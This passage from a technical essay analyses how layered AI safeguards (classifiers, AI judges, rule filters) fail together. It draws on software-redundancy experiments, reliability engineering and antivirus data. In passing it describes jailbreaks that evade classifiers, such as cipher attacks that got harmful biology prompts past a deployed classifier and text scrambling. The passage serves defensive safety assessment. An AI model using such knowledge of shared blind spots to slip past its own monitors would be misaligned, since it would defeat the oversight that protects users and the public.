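Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why it generally does not. They imagined a population of programmers and let θ(x) be the proportion whose program would fail on input x. If we draw two programs from this population at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the draws are independent. Write θ(D) for the value of θ at a random input, and p for its mean. Averaging over inputs gives

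P(both fail) = E[θ(D)²] = p² + Var θ(D).

The last step is the definition of variance. Variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Separately written programs therefore fail independently, on average, only if every such input is equally likely to defeat a randomly chosen program. The same equation holds for two layers with the same θ. In the hard-request example, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.022)² ≈ 0.054. Adding p² = 0.01 gives the 6.4% in the table.

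Eckhardt and Lee's illustration uses two coins. Under one condition each comes up tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

Programs that rarely fail can still fail together much more often than independence predicts. In one hypothetical population in Eckhardt and Lee's paper, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A single program fails on about 0.02% of inputs, but two programs drawn from this population would fail together about 145 times as often as the product rule predicts. If the system takes a majority vote, five programs would be enough to push its failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but in Eckhardt and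 Lee's model it takes seventeen.

The result is an average over all possible pairs, and a particular pair can fail together less often. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, even if their programmers came from a population with a large Var θ. A developer can therefore use the equation to estimate what to expect from a second layer that another team has yet to build. Once both layers exist, only a joint test can measure how much their failures overlap. When the layers have different θ functions, the covariance of θ₁(D) and θ₂(D) replaces the variance, and it can be negative.

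### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly, a year after Eckhardt and Lee's report. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write their own version of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

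Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs with two or more failures. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

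Some pairs overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two programs failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure. Many other pairs shared no failures.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would make θ vary. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

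Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students disputed the result, objecting that the student programmers had followed no prescribed development method, that the problem was small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also reported that in their own six-language experiment, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

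In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that independence concerns failures, not faults. Programs in their experiment had sometimes failed on the same input because of faults in unrelated parts of the code, so counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail independently. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested independence. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method similar to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion as theirs. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that study.

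The reply makes a convincing case that the failures were not independent. It leaves open how far better methods might reduce the overlap, since nobody had run a controlled comparison. Redundancy still helped in the experiment. By Knight and Leveson's figures, an average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while an average group of three programs that voted on the answer failed on about 0.004%.

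In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

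Most failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents' programs tested the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Using a different programming language did not help. In each of Python, Rust and Pascal, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. No trio failed more than 419 times, although the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting removed failures that occurred in only one of the three programs, even very frequent ones, but could not correct a mistake that two of them shared.

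Testing may make the remaining failures more alike. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing might catch the faults unique to one program and miss the ones that programs share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which testing makes versions more reliable but less diverse.

In the hard-request example, suppose that further training eliminates every miss on the easier 90% of requests. Each layer's miss rate falls from 10% to 8%. Under the product rule, the joint rate should fall by more than a third, but it only falls from 6.44% to 6.40%. Yang found something similar when testing checks on AI agents' actions. Extra rules reduced a rule-based layer's miss rate by 20%, but they stopped none of the harmful actions that both the original rules and three AI judges had missed.

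### Uncertainty about the miss rates

So far D has varied from one request to the next, but the same calculation applies when D is fixed and the assessor does not know its value. Suppose an assessor thinks two layers are equally likely to both miss 5% of harmful requests or both miss 15%, with independent misses in either case. Each layer's expected miss rate is 10%, and multiplying the two rates gives 1%. But the expected joint miss rate is the average of 0.25% and 2.25%, which is 1.25%. The difference of 0.25 percentage points is the variance of the uncertain miss rate.

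This effect can be as large as that of hard requests. If there is a 10% chance that attackers already know a trick that makes each layer miss 80% of requests, and a 90% chance that each layer misses 2.2%, the expected joint miss rate is again 6.4%. The stack then lets through either 64% of harmful requests or almost none. Enough testing against real attacks would show which, whereas in the original example more testing would not change the 6.4%.

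Uncertainty produces this dependence only if the layers share it. If the assessor is unsure about each miss rate for separate reasons, the expected product equals the product of the expected rates. In probabilistic risk assessment, components are treated as correlated if their failure rates come from the same uncertain distribution. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that the usual calculation for such components overestimates how often a group fails, and that treating the data as uncorrelated is more realistic. Their argument seems right for two components that merely resemble each other, but it is less persuasive for two classifiers whose miss rates come from the same benchmark, because a benchmark that omits the attacks people really use will make both look too strong.

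### Shared causes in AI safeguards

An unfamiliar topic or language may weaken every layer, because classifiers generally do worse on text unlike their training data. But a topic that is unfamiliar to one layer may be familiar to another. In Yang's experiment, the rule-based layer missed 6.1% of harmful actions in a collection whose examples had helped to improve the rules, and 52.9% in a collection about cloud services and other infrastructure that the rules did not target. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the layer stopped 17 more of those actions, but all four AI judges had already stopped each of those 17. A topic that weakens the rules but doesn't affect the judges still satisfies the condition, since a constant θ counts as increasing, but it adds nothing to the covariance.

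A shared base model can make the same requests unfamiliar to two layers, although the model is not itself a feature that varies between requests. If two classifiers start from the same model and learn from similar examples, their θ functions will probably be much alike, which is close to the situation that Eckhardt and Lee analysed.

Two safeguards that share no training data can still both depend on the model they protect. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that a model's safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of its answer. A prompt that pushes the model away from refusing in those tokens may also mislead a probe that reads the model's activations and a filter that uses the model's estimates of how likely the text is. The paper treats this as one possible explanation of correlated failures. Others include difficulty, which can correlate any two detectors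 however they work.

Unclear rules could also make safeguards fail together. If a policy doesn't specify whether a chemistry question counts as harmful, separate teams may all choose to allow it. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to a similar ambiguity in the specification's rules for how programs should compare angles.

Disguising a request by scrambling its text may make it harder for a classifier to recognize but easier for a filter that blocks improbable text to catch. Making the text more fluent reverses both effects. Since neither change weakens both layers, the theorems don't determine the sign of φ.

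### Testing for a hidden difficulty

The model is testable only because it requires a single scale on which every layer gets weaker. Without that requirement, the claim that some hidden variable explains the misses can't be tested. If the layers are deterministic, the full text of the request determines every result, so the layers are trivially independent given the text.

Psychologists have studied this problem in exams, where a student's ability affects the answer to every question. For safeguards, each request corresponds to a student and each layer to a question. Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, proved that if one hidden variable acts on all the results in the same direction, and the results are otherwise independent, they satisfy a condition called conditional association. This means that if we divide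 the layers into two groups and select requests by any rule that uses only the second group's results, then any two increasing functions of the first group's results have non-negative covariance among the selected requests.

With three layers, for example, we can look only at the requests that layer 3 stopped. In the hard-request example, layers 1 and 2 both miss about 1.5% of these requests, compared with 0.16% if their misses were independent within this subset, so the data are consistent with a single difficulty scale. In the earlier example, where layer 3 missed exactly the requests that both other layers missed, the correlation in this subset was −0.5. No single difficulty scale can produce that correlation, even though the misses are associated.

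Two layers are not enough for such a test, because any non-negative correlation between them is compatible with a hidden difficulty D. If φ is not negative, we can set D equal to layer 1's own result. Layer 2's miss rate then does not fall as D rises, and the layers are independent given D because layer 1 no longer varies.

Larger stacks instead have too many conditions to check. Ellis and Sijtsma (2023) note in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models* that most patterns of answers never occur in samples of 100 to 10,000 people. Researchers therefore test selected consequences. One is the lattice condition, which conditional association implies for binary results. Another is that any two layers should have non-negative covariance among requests that the same number of other layers miss.

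Ellis and Sijtsma show that several common tests, including those based on pairwise correlations and the lattice condition, cannot distinguish one hidden variable from several independent ones that each affect a separate group of questions. Their own test groups people by a weighted sum of their answers to the other questions. Among people with nearly equal sums, those who score higher on one ability tend to score lower on the other, so answers to questions about different abilities become negatively correlated.

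The number of hidden variables matters little for checking the product rule, because several independent features that weaken every layer also make the misses associated. A negative covariance in a selected subset of requests can therefore rule out a single difficulty scale without making the product rule any safer. A clearly negative covariance over all requests would be more informative, since associated misses cannot have negative covariance, however many hidden variables there are.

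A developer can also group requests by an observable feature, such as language or how often a separate model misses them, and check whether every layer's miss rate rises from one group to the next. This test shows the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the dependence between AI judges, depending on how difficulty was measured and whether referring an action to a human counted as a miss.

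## When do safeguards fail together less often than independence predicts?

Positive association can fail when a feature that helps a request get past one layer makes another layer more likely to catch it. For example, scrambled text can evade a classifier but trigger a filter for improbable text. If requests differ only in how scrambled they are, and the layers otherwise err independently, both layers miss the same request no more often than the product of their individual miss rates predicts.

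Real requests vary in many ways at once. A rare topic may make both layers more likely to fail, while scrambling makes one more likely to fail and the other less likely, so the sign of φ depends on which effect is larger.

### The Littlewood–Miller equation

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that work by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own function θ, because inputs that often defeat programs written one way may rarely defeat programs written another way. For two layers that miss independently once we fix D, both miss a given request with probability θ₁(D)θ₂(D). Averaging over requests gives

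P(both miss) = E[θ₁(D)θ₂(D)] = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁(D), θ₂(D)).

The covariance can be positive or negative when the two functions differ. Here D can be any description of the request, not only a scale of difficulty.

For example, suppose half of harmful requests are in English and half are in Chinese, and that layer 1 was trained mostly on English text and layer 2 mostly on Chinese text.

| | Chinese requests | English requests | All requests | Product rule |
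|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 misses | 19% | 1% | 10% | – |
| Layer 2 misses | 1% | 19% | 10% | – |
| Both miss | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% | 1% |

The covariance is −0.0081, so φ is −0.09, close to the lowest possible value (−0.11) for two layers that each miss 10% of requests. The product rule predicts a joint miss rate about five times the actual one. If the developer had built the second layer the same way as layer 1, the share of requests missed by both would have been (0.19² + 0.01²)/2, or 1.81%.

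Mixing methods helps more generally. Since (θ₁ − θ₂)² is never negative, E[θ₁θ₂] is at most the average of E[θ₁²] and E[θ₂²]. A mixed pair therefore misses no more, on average, than the mean of the two single-method pairs. For a stack of five layers and three equally good methods A, B and C, Littlewood and Miller proved that AABBC is better than AAABC. The methods have to be about equally good. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a weak method can make a mixed pair worse than two layers built with the stronger method, however different the weak method's failures are.

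None of this guarantees a joint miss rate below the product rule's figure, because a few requests that get past every layer can cancel the benefit. Suppose that 1% of requests in the example get past both layers whatever their language. Each layer then misses 10.9% of requests, and both miss 1.19%, which is exactly the product rule's figure (0.109²). The two layers' misses are uncorrelated overall, even though the layers have opposite weaknesses on the other 99% of requests.

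### Negative association

For a stack of any size, the product rule would be a safe estimate if the misses had a property that Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, defined. Random variables X₁, …, Xₙ are negatively associated if

Cov(f(Xᵢ, i ∈ A), g(Xⱼ, j ∈ B)) ≤ 0

for every two increasing functions f and g and every two groups A and B with no member in common. The groups cannot overlap because a variable that varies at all has positive covariance with itself.

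The step-by-step argument for associated misses works here too, with each inequality reversed, because X₁ and the product X₂X₃⋯Xₙ depend on separate groups of layers. Hence

P(all n layers miss) ≤ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Three negatively associated layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss at most 0.1%. But if their false alarms are also negatively associated, the layers together stop at least as many harmless requests as they would under independence.

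Joag-Dev and Proschan showed that jointly normal variables with negative correlations are negatively associated, and that increasing functions of separate groups of negatively associated variables are too. So if several classifiers' harmlessness scores followed a joint normal distribution with negative correlations, their misses would be negatively associated whatever the cut-offs. Misses are also negatively associated if each request uses exactly one trick and each trick defeats a different layer.

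Three or more layers can all fail together more often than independence predicts, even when every pair is negatively correlated. Suppose three layers all miss the same 0.5% of requests, and each also misses a separate 9.5% that the other two stop. Each layer then misses 10% in total. Any two layers both miss 0.5% of requests, half the 1% that the product rule predicts, so φ is −0.06 for every pair. But the product rule predicts that all three will miss only 0.1%, a fifth of the actual rate.

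### Choosing and training layers to differ

For φ to be negative, each layer has to be strongest where the other is weakest. Using different mechanisms is the obvious way to get different θ functions, but if the layers' misses are merely unrelated, φ is zero. Littlewood and colleagues describe how a manager might get a negative φ by choosing two methods that are equally good on average but work best on different classes of input. They add that managers seldom know enough to do so. People's knowledge of a method is usually about the mistakes it encourages, and much less often about how frequently those mistakes will cause failures in use.

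Training one layer on another's misses is meant to reduce the number of requests that both miss. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of requests and the correlation between their misses, φ, is 0.3. Layer 2 then misses 37% of the requests that layer 1 missed and 7% of those that layer 1 stopped. If training changes only the 37%, it has to bring that rate below 7% before φ becomes negative and the layers fail together less often than independence predicts. Engineers would have to eliminate more than four-fifths of the joint misses, on new attacks as well as on those in the training set. Halving the joint misses would leave φ positive but would still cut the share of requests that both layers miss from 3.7% to 1.85%.

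Improving one layer without considering the other can make their failures more correlated. In Yang's experiment, the extra cloud rules raised the rule layer's correlation with all four AI judges on the infrastructure collection, because the only misses they fixed were cases the judges already caught.

### Evasion that spoils the answer

An attacker needs an answer that is useful as well as unblocked, so we can treat the model's competence as a last layer, which fails when the answer is useful. If the disguises that fool a classifier also confuse the model, these two layers fail together less often than independence predicts.

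Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss of accuracy using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, or reworded mathematics problems to appear to be about bombs. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with the unrestricted model's. Accuracy fell by up to 92%, but jailbreaks that were about equally good at preventing refusals reduced it by very different amounts, and some barely reduced it.

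The performance loss from jailbreaking has since shrunk for stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Part of the difference arises because nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones cannot. If the performance loss is treated as the last layer of safeguards, a 7.7% loss would stop about one in thirteen correct answers.

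An average also hides the attacks that matter most. Some complex ciphers got most of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifier, but reduced the model's performance by about a third. The strongest attack got 92% to 100% of the prompts through and reduced performance by less than 5%. Optimising it further against the classifier did not make the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for frontier models should not rely on attacks causing a meaningful loss of capability. The loss may be greater on long tasks. It averaged 40% in a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent.

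### Antivirus engines on the same files

Antivirus software offers a large natural experiment in diversity, because many companies separately build engines to detect the same threats. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) tested 32 engines on 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected in 2008. They submitted each program daily for up to 30 days to a service that ran the engines, then excluded the six engines that missed more than 10%.

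No single engine caught everything. Almost a quarter of the 325 possible pairs of the remaining 26 engines caught everything, as did just over half of the possible trios. On average, a pair missed about a tenth as much as a single engine. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) reports broadly consistent results for 922 newer samples and 42 engines.

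Independent misses would have produced more than a tenfold gain. Bishop and colleagues group the engines by miss rate, and even if every engine had the highest rate in its group, the average would be about 4.4%. With independent misses, the average pair would then miss at most 4.4% as often as the average single engine, an improvement of at least about 23-fold. The engines' misses therefore seem to have been positively dependent on average. At least one program got past 14 of the 26 engines on the same day, which would be practically impossible if the engines failed independently.

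In the study, the share of N-engine combinations that missed anything fell much faster than exponentially as N grew, roughly as p to the power N² for a constant p. This does not show negative dependence, because the share counts combinations with any miss and ignores how often each one fails. A single program that defeats 14 of 26 engines is enough to produce such a curve. It defeats 54% of single engines, so an exponential decline would leave 0.2% of ten-engine combinations with a miss. The actual share is 0.02%, because each engine drawn from the 14 leaves fewer of them to draw, and it reaches zero at 15 engines.

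The study is also limited as evidence about AI safeguards. It covers only the part of each product that matches files against known signatures, and the testing service shared samples with all the vendors, which probably made the engines more alike. The collection contained no harmless files, so Bishop and colleagues could not measure the false alarms that each extra engine adds.

### Records that reverse the sign

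A developer can find a negative correlation between layers' misses in operating records even when none exists. For two layers, the covariance of the misses is μ(11)μ(00) − μ(10)μ(01). A log of requests that at least one layer stopped contains no joint misses, so μ(11) is zero. A review of cases that at least one layer missed contains no joint stops, so μ(00) is zero. Either way, the recorded covariance is −μ(10)μ(01), which cannot be positive.

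In the earlier example where 10% of requests are hard, φ is 0.6. It would be −0.04 if computed from the log of stopped requests and −0.36 if computed from the review of failures.

Testing later layers only on requests that an earlier layer missed can cause the same problem. Suppose 10% of harmful requests use a cipher and 10%, independently, use a rare language. Layer 1 misses requests with either feature, layer 2 misses those with a cipher, and layer 3 misses those in a rare language. Over all harmful requests, the misses of layers 2 and 3 are independent. But among the 19% that layer 1 misses, any request without a cipher must be in a rare language, so φ between the misses of layers 2 and 3 is −0.9. This makes the two layers look almost perfectly complementary, even though all three layers miss together on 1% of harmful requests, more than five times the 0.19% that the product rule gives.

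With only two layers, a sequential record gives the correct joint miss rate, which is layer 1's miss rate times layer 2's miss rate on the requests it received. The record cannot show the sign of φ, because layer 2 never processed the requests that layer 1 stopped. Layer 2's miss rate on a benchmark cannot reliably fill this gap, because the benchmark may be harder than real traffic. Suppose layer 2 misses 37% of the harmful requests that reach it and 50% of those in a difficult benchmark. The layers then seem negatively dependent, but layer 2 might miss only 10% of all the harmful requests that users send, which would make the dependence positive.

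The remedy is to run every layer on the same labelled sample of requests, regardless of the other layers' decisions. Even this needs care if one layer alters the prompt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* notes that the next layer then receives a different input.

### How strong is the evidence for negative dependence?

The clearest measured case comes from an artificial software experiment. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods for two sets of programs and found it positive in the Knight–Leveson data but negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one" and note that finding it took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, which no real project would have. At the time, they saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation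 in a real application.

Among AI safeguards, the closest candidates are Yang's pairs of a rule layer and an AI judge. Their correlations (φ) ranged from −0.038 to +0.051, and none was statistically significant. Such pairs are valuable even if φ is slightly positive, but they do not justify treating the product of the two layers' failure rates as an upper bound on how often both fail.

Small samples make true negative dependence hard to confirm. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses have a φ of −0.05, both miss 0.55% of requests, compared with 1% under independence. Over Yang's 560 harmful actions, that would mean about three expected joint misses instead of between five and six, a difference too small to detect reliably. A test would need about 3,000 harmful requests to have a good chance of detecting it.

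## How large can the error from assuming independence be?

The layers' separate miss rates confine the joint miss rate to a range. A request that gets past every layer gets past the best one, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest pᵢ. Any other request is stopped by at least one layer, and the share of such requests is at most the sum of the layers' stop rates, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). Subtracting this sum from 1 gives the lower end of the range:

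max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n layers miss) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

These are the Fréchet bounds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that they can't be tightened without further information, and that the lower bound is often zero. For two layers, it is zero unless their miss rates average more than 50%. Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests could therefore both miss the same request anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. Testing each layer separately guarantees only that the stack misses no more than its best layer does.

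The same bounds are more useful when every part of a system has to work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate checks on an AI agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements, and all three guarantees must hold. If each holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%, however they depend on one another. For rare events such as misses, the lower bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

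Association raises the lower bound on the joint miss rate to the product p₁p₂⋯pₙ but doesn't change the upper bound, which is the miss rate of the best layer. The joint rate reaches this upper bound if, for example, requests vary only in difficulty and each layer misses every request above its own threshold. The misses are then associated because they are all increasing functions of difficulty, but the weaker layers stop nothing that the best layer misses. For three layers that each miss 10% of requests, association allows any joint miss rate from 0.1% to 10%, so the product rule could be too low by a factor of up to 100. Each additional layer with a 10% miss rate multiplies this maximum factor by ten.

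### Why the error can grow as layers improve

If two layers have the same miss rate p, they both miss p² + φp(1 − p) of harmful requests. Dividing by the product rule's p² gives

coupling ratio = 1 + φ(1 − p)/p.

The table applies this formula to a million harmful requests, with φ = 0.3 throughout.

| Each layer misses | Joint misses under the product rule | Joint misses if φ = 0.3 | Coupling ratio |
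|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 37,000 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 3,070 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 301 | 301 |

Layer 2 misses a share p + φ(1 − p) of the requests that layer 1 missed. As p falls, this share approaches φ rather than zero. If both layers become ten times better, the product rule predicts that the stack becomes a hundred times better, but with φ fixed at 0.3 it becomes only about ten times better. The error shrinks in absolute terms, from 27,000 requests to 300, but the ratio of actual to predicted misses matters more to a developer who claims that a catastrophic request gets through only once in a million attempts.

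A fixed φ is an assumption, however, and φ may rise or fall as layers improve. For two layers with the same θ, the Eckhardt–Lee equation gives a coupling ratio of 1 + Var θ(D)/p². If an improvement halves θ for every request, the variance and p² both fall to a quarter of their old values, so the ratio does not change. In the hard-request example, where 10% of requests defeat each layer 80% of the time, halving θ would leave the ratio at 6.4 but lower φ from 0.6 to 0.29. The ratio, and with it the relative error, grows when an improvement mainly removes misses on easier requests. Eliminating only those misses would raise the ratio to 10, while halving only the misses on hard requests would lower it to 4.6.

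### When the miss rates differ

Two layers with different miss rates cannot have a φ of 1, because they would have to miss exactly the same requests. If p₁ is the smaller rate, both layers miss at most p₁ of requests. Substituting that limit into the formula for φ gives the ceiling that Yang uses:

φ ≤ √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

For layers with miss rates of 1% and 10%, the maximum φ is 0.30. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection. If both layers have miss rates of 10%, however, the second layer still stops 63% of what the first misses when φ is 0.30.

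Comparing φ across pairs can therefore be misleading. A pair of 10% layers with φ = 0.35 looks more dependent than the completely overlapping pair with φ = 0.30. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed such a reversal in experiments with AI agents and reproduced it on two other systems. They recommend caution with φ when failure rates differ, and report the odds ratio as well, μ(11)μ(00) / (μ(10)μ(01)), which has no such ceiling. It is about 10 for the pair of 10% layers and infinite for the completely overlapping pair. Yang instead divides φ by its maximum. The original φ and the two miss rates are enough to calculate the joint miss rate without either correction.

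### How many layers is a stack worth?

We can also express the joint miss rate as a number of independent layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the miss rates, (p₁p₂⋯pₙ)^(1/n). If k independent layers each missed a share g of requests, they would all miss gᵏ. Setting gᵏ equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for k gives the effective number of layers:

k = ln P(all n layers miss) / ln g.

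Yang introduced this measure by adapting a method ecologists use to count species. The measure equals n when the product rule is exact and exceeds n when the layers fail together less often than the rule predicts.

In the hard-request example, each layer misses 10% of requests and two layers both miss 6.4%, so the two are equivalent to ln 0.064 / ln 0.1 = 1.19 independent layers. Three are equivalent to 1.29. With φ fixed at 0.3, two layers that each miss 10% are equivalent to 1.43 independent layers, but two that each miss 0.1% are equivalent to only 1.17.

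In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposes seven layers of safeguards for government chatbots and argues from theory that, even with correlated failures, layering can make a successful attack ten to a hundred times less likely than a single layer does. By the same calculation, if every layer missed 10% of attacks, the seven together would be as effective as two to three independent layers.

Complete overlap does not always give an effective number of 1. Since the joint miss rate is at most the smallest pᵢ, the effective number is at least

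ln(min pᵢ) / ln g.

This floor is 1 if all the miss rates are equal, and higher otherwise. For layers that miss 1% and 10% of requests, g is 3.2% and the floor is 1.33. Even if the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses, it raises g, so a stack with a 1% joint miss rate counts as more than one average layer.

The effective number is almost useless when the layers are very unequal. One of Yang's layers was a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of harmful actions. Paired with an AI judge, it had an effective number of 1.91 to 1.97, but the floor was already 1.83 to 1.88, so the high value is little evidence of independence. Yang therefore reports the floor beside every estimate. A high effective number also doesn't mean a stack is safe. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful requests have an effective number of exactly two and still let a quarter of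 those requests through.

### Requests that defeat every layer

Suppose 1% of harmful requests get past every layer the developer can build, perhaps because nothing in their wording reveals their purpose. Then the joint miss rate can't fall below 1%, however many layers the developer adds. If each layer misses 10%, the effective number of layers can't exceed ln 0.01 / ln 0.1 = 2.

Reliability engineers build a similar floor into their calculations with the beta-factor model. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause, such as flooding or a calibration mistake, disables several components. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe how the model divides each component's failures in two. A share β comes from causes that disable every redundant component at once, and the remaining share, 1 − β, is independent. For two layers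 with the same miss rate p, this gives

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²,

and a coupling ratio of about β/p + (1 − β)². If β is 0.1, the ratio is 1.8 for two 10% layers and about 100 for two 0.1% layers. For rare misses β is nearly equal to φ, because each is close to the chance that layer 2 misses a request that layer 1 has missed.

The model also implies that further layers quickly stop helping. With β = 0.1 and p = 10%, common causes make all the layers miss 1% of requests. Two layers miss 1.81% together, three miss 1.07% and four miss 1.01%, while the product rule predicts 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

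Engineers often hold β constant when they change p, but that may be too optimistic. If 1% of requests defeat every layer and better training cuts each layer's miss rate from 10% to 2%, β rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The training removed only independent misses, so shared misses make up a larger share of the rest.

### What values of β do engineers use?

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It sets β with a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, design diversity and staff training. According to Hauge and colleagues, the resulting β is at most 5% for the logic units that process signals, and at most 10% for sensors and for the valves that act on their signals. A worked example in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508* (2024) uses 10% for pressure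 transmitters. An older method by Humphreys allows values up to 30%.

Field data suggest that some of these figures are too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. A 2013 industry handbook had used 5% to 7% for the same equipment. Its next edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), updated the β values and drew on much more operating experience.

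Even with good records, the estimate of β depends on how one counts failures. Among 346 level transmitters, 54 had failed without triggering an automatic alarm, 13 of them in three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two devices. Counting every device gives a β of 13/54, or 24%, while counting each event as a pair of failures gives 6/47, or 13%. Real common causes also often disable only part of a group, as in the event that disabled nine devices, whereas the model assumes that they disable all of it.

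US nuclear analysts avoid this assumption by estimating a separate alpha factor for each number of components that fail together. For a redundant pair, the relevant factor is the share of failure events in which both components fail. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give a generic value of 2%, based on data from 1997 to 2015, compared with 4% previously. Their highest estimate for a particular kind of failure is 15.3%, for the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water and can clog in extreme conditions. An alpha factor counts a double failure once, whereas β counts both failed components, so for a pair, an alpha factor of a corresponds to β = 2a/(1 + a).

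| Basis for the estimate | β | Coupling ratio if each component fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 checklist, logic units | 0.5–5% | 6–51 |
| IEC 61508 checklist, sensors and valves | 1–10% | 11–101 |
| Oil and gas field data (Hauge and colleagues) | 11–20% | 111–201 |
| US nuclear plants, generic pair (Ma and Kvarfordt) | about 4% | 41 |
| US nuclear plants, clogged intake screens (Ma and Kvarfordt) | about 27% | 266 |

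Even with the smallest β in the table, joint failures are six times as common as the product rule predicts. These industries therefore treat some dependence as normal, and their standard methods require designers to include it.

The nuclear figures are still changing. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) now prefer estimates that start from data on the same type of component. Their starting values for strainers, which include the intake screens, are two to three times the generic ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40% to 70% lower. The number of common-cause events recorded each year fell from about 33 in 1997–2001 to about 3 in 2017–2020. This decline is good for safety but makes future estimates harder to produce.

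None of these values is a sensible default for AI safeguards. Two pumps usually fail for separate reasons, such as a worn bearing in one of them, but two classifiers in a stack always judge the same request, so anything confusing about it can affect both. In Yang's experiment, the median φ between pairs of AI judges was 0.34 or 0.43, depending on whether referring an action to a human counted as a miss. Both figures are higher than any β in the table. The industrial data are useful mainly as a precedent for measuring dependence.

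### A minimum error from one shared feature

Campanino's *A Lower Bound for the Covariance of Positive Events* strengthens the FKG theorem by giving a minimum for the covariance. The minimum depends on how often an input is pivotal, meaning that changing it alone would change the result.

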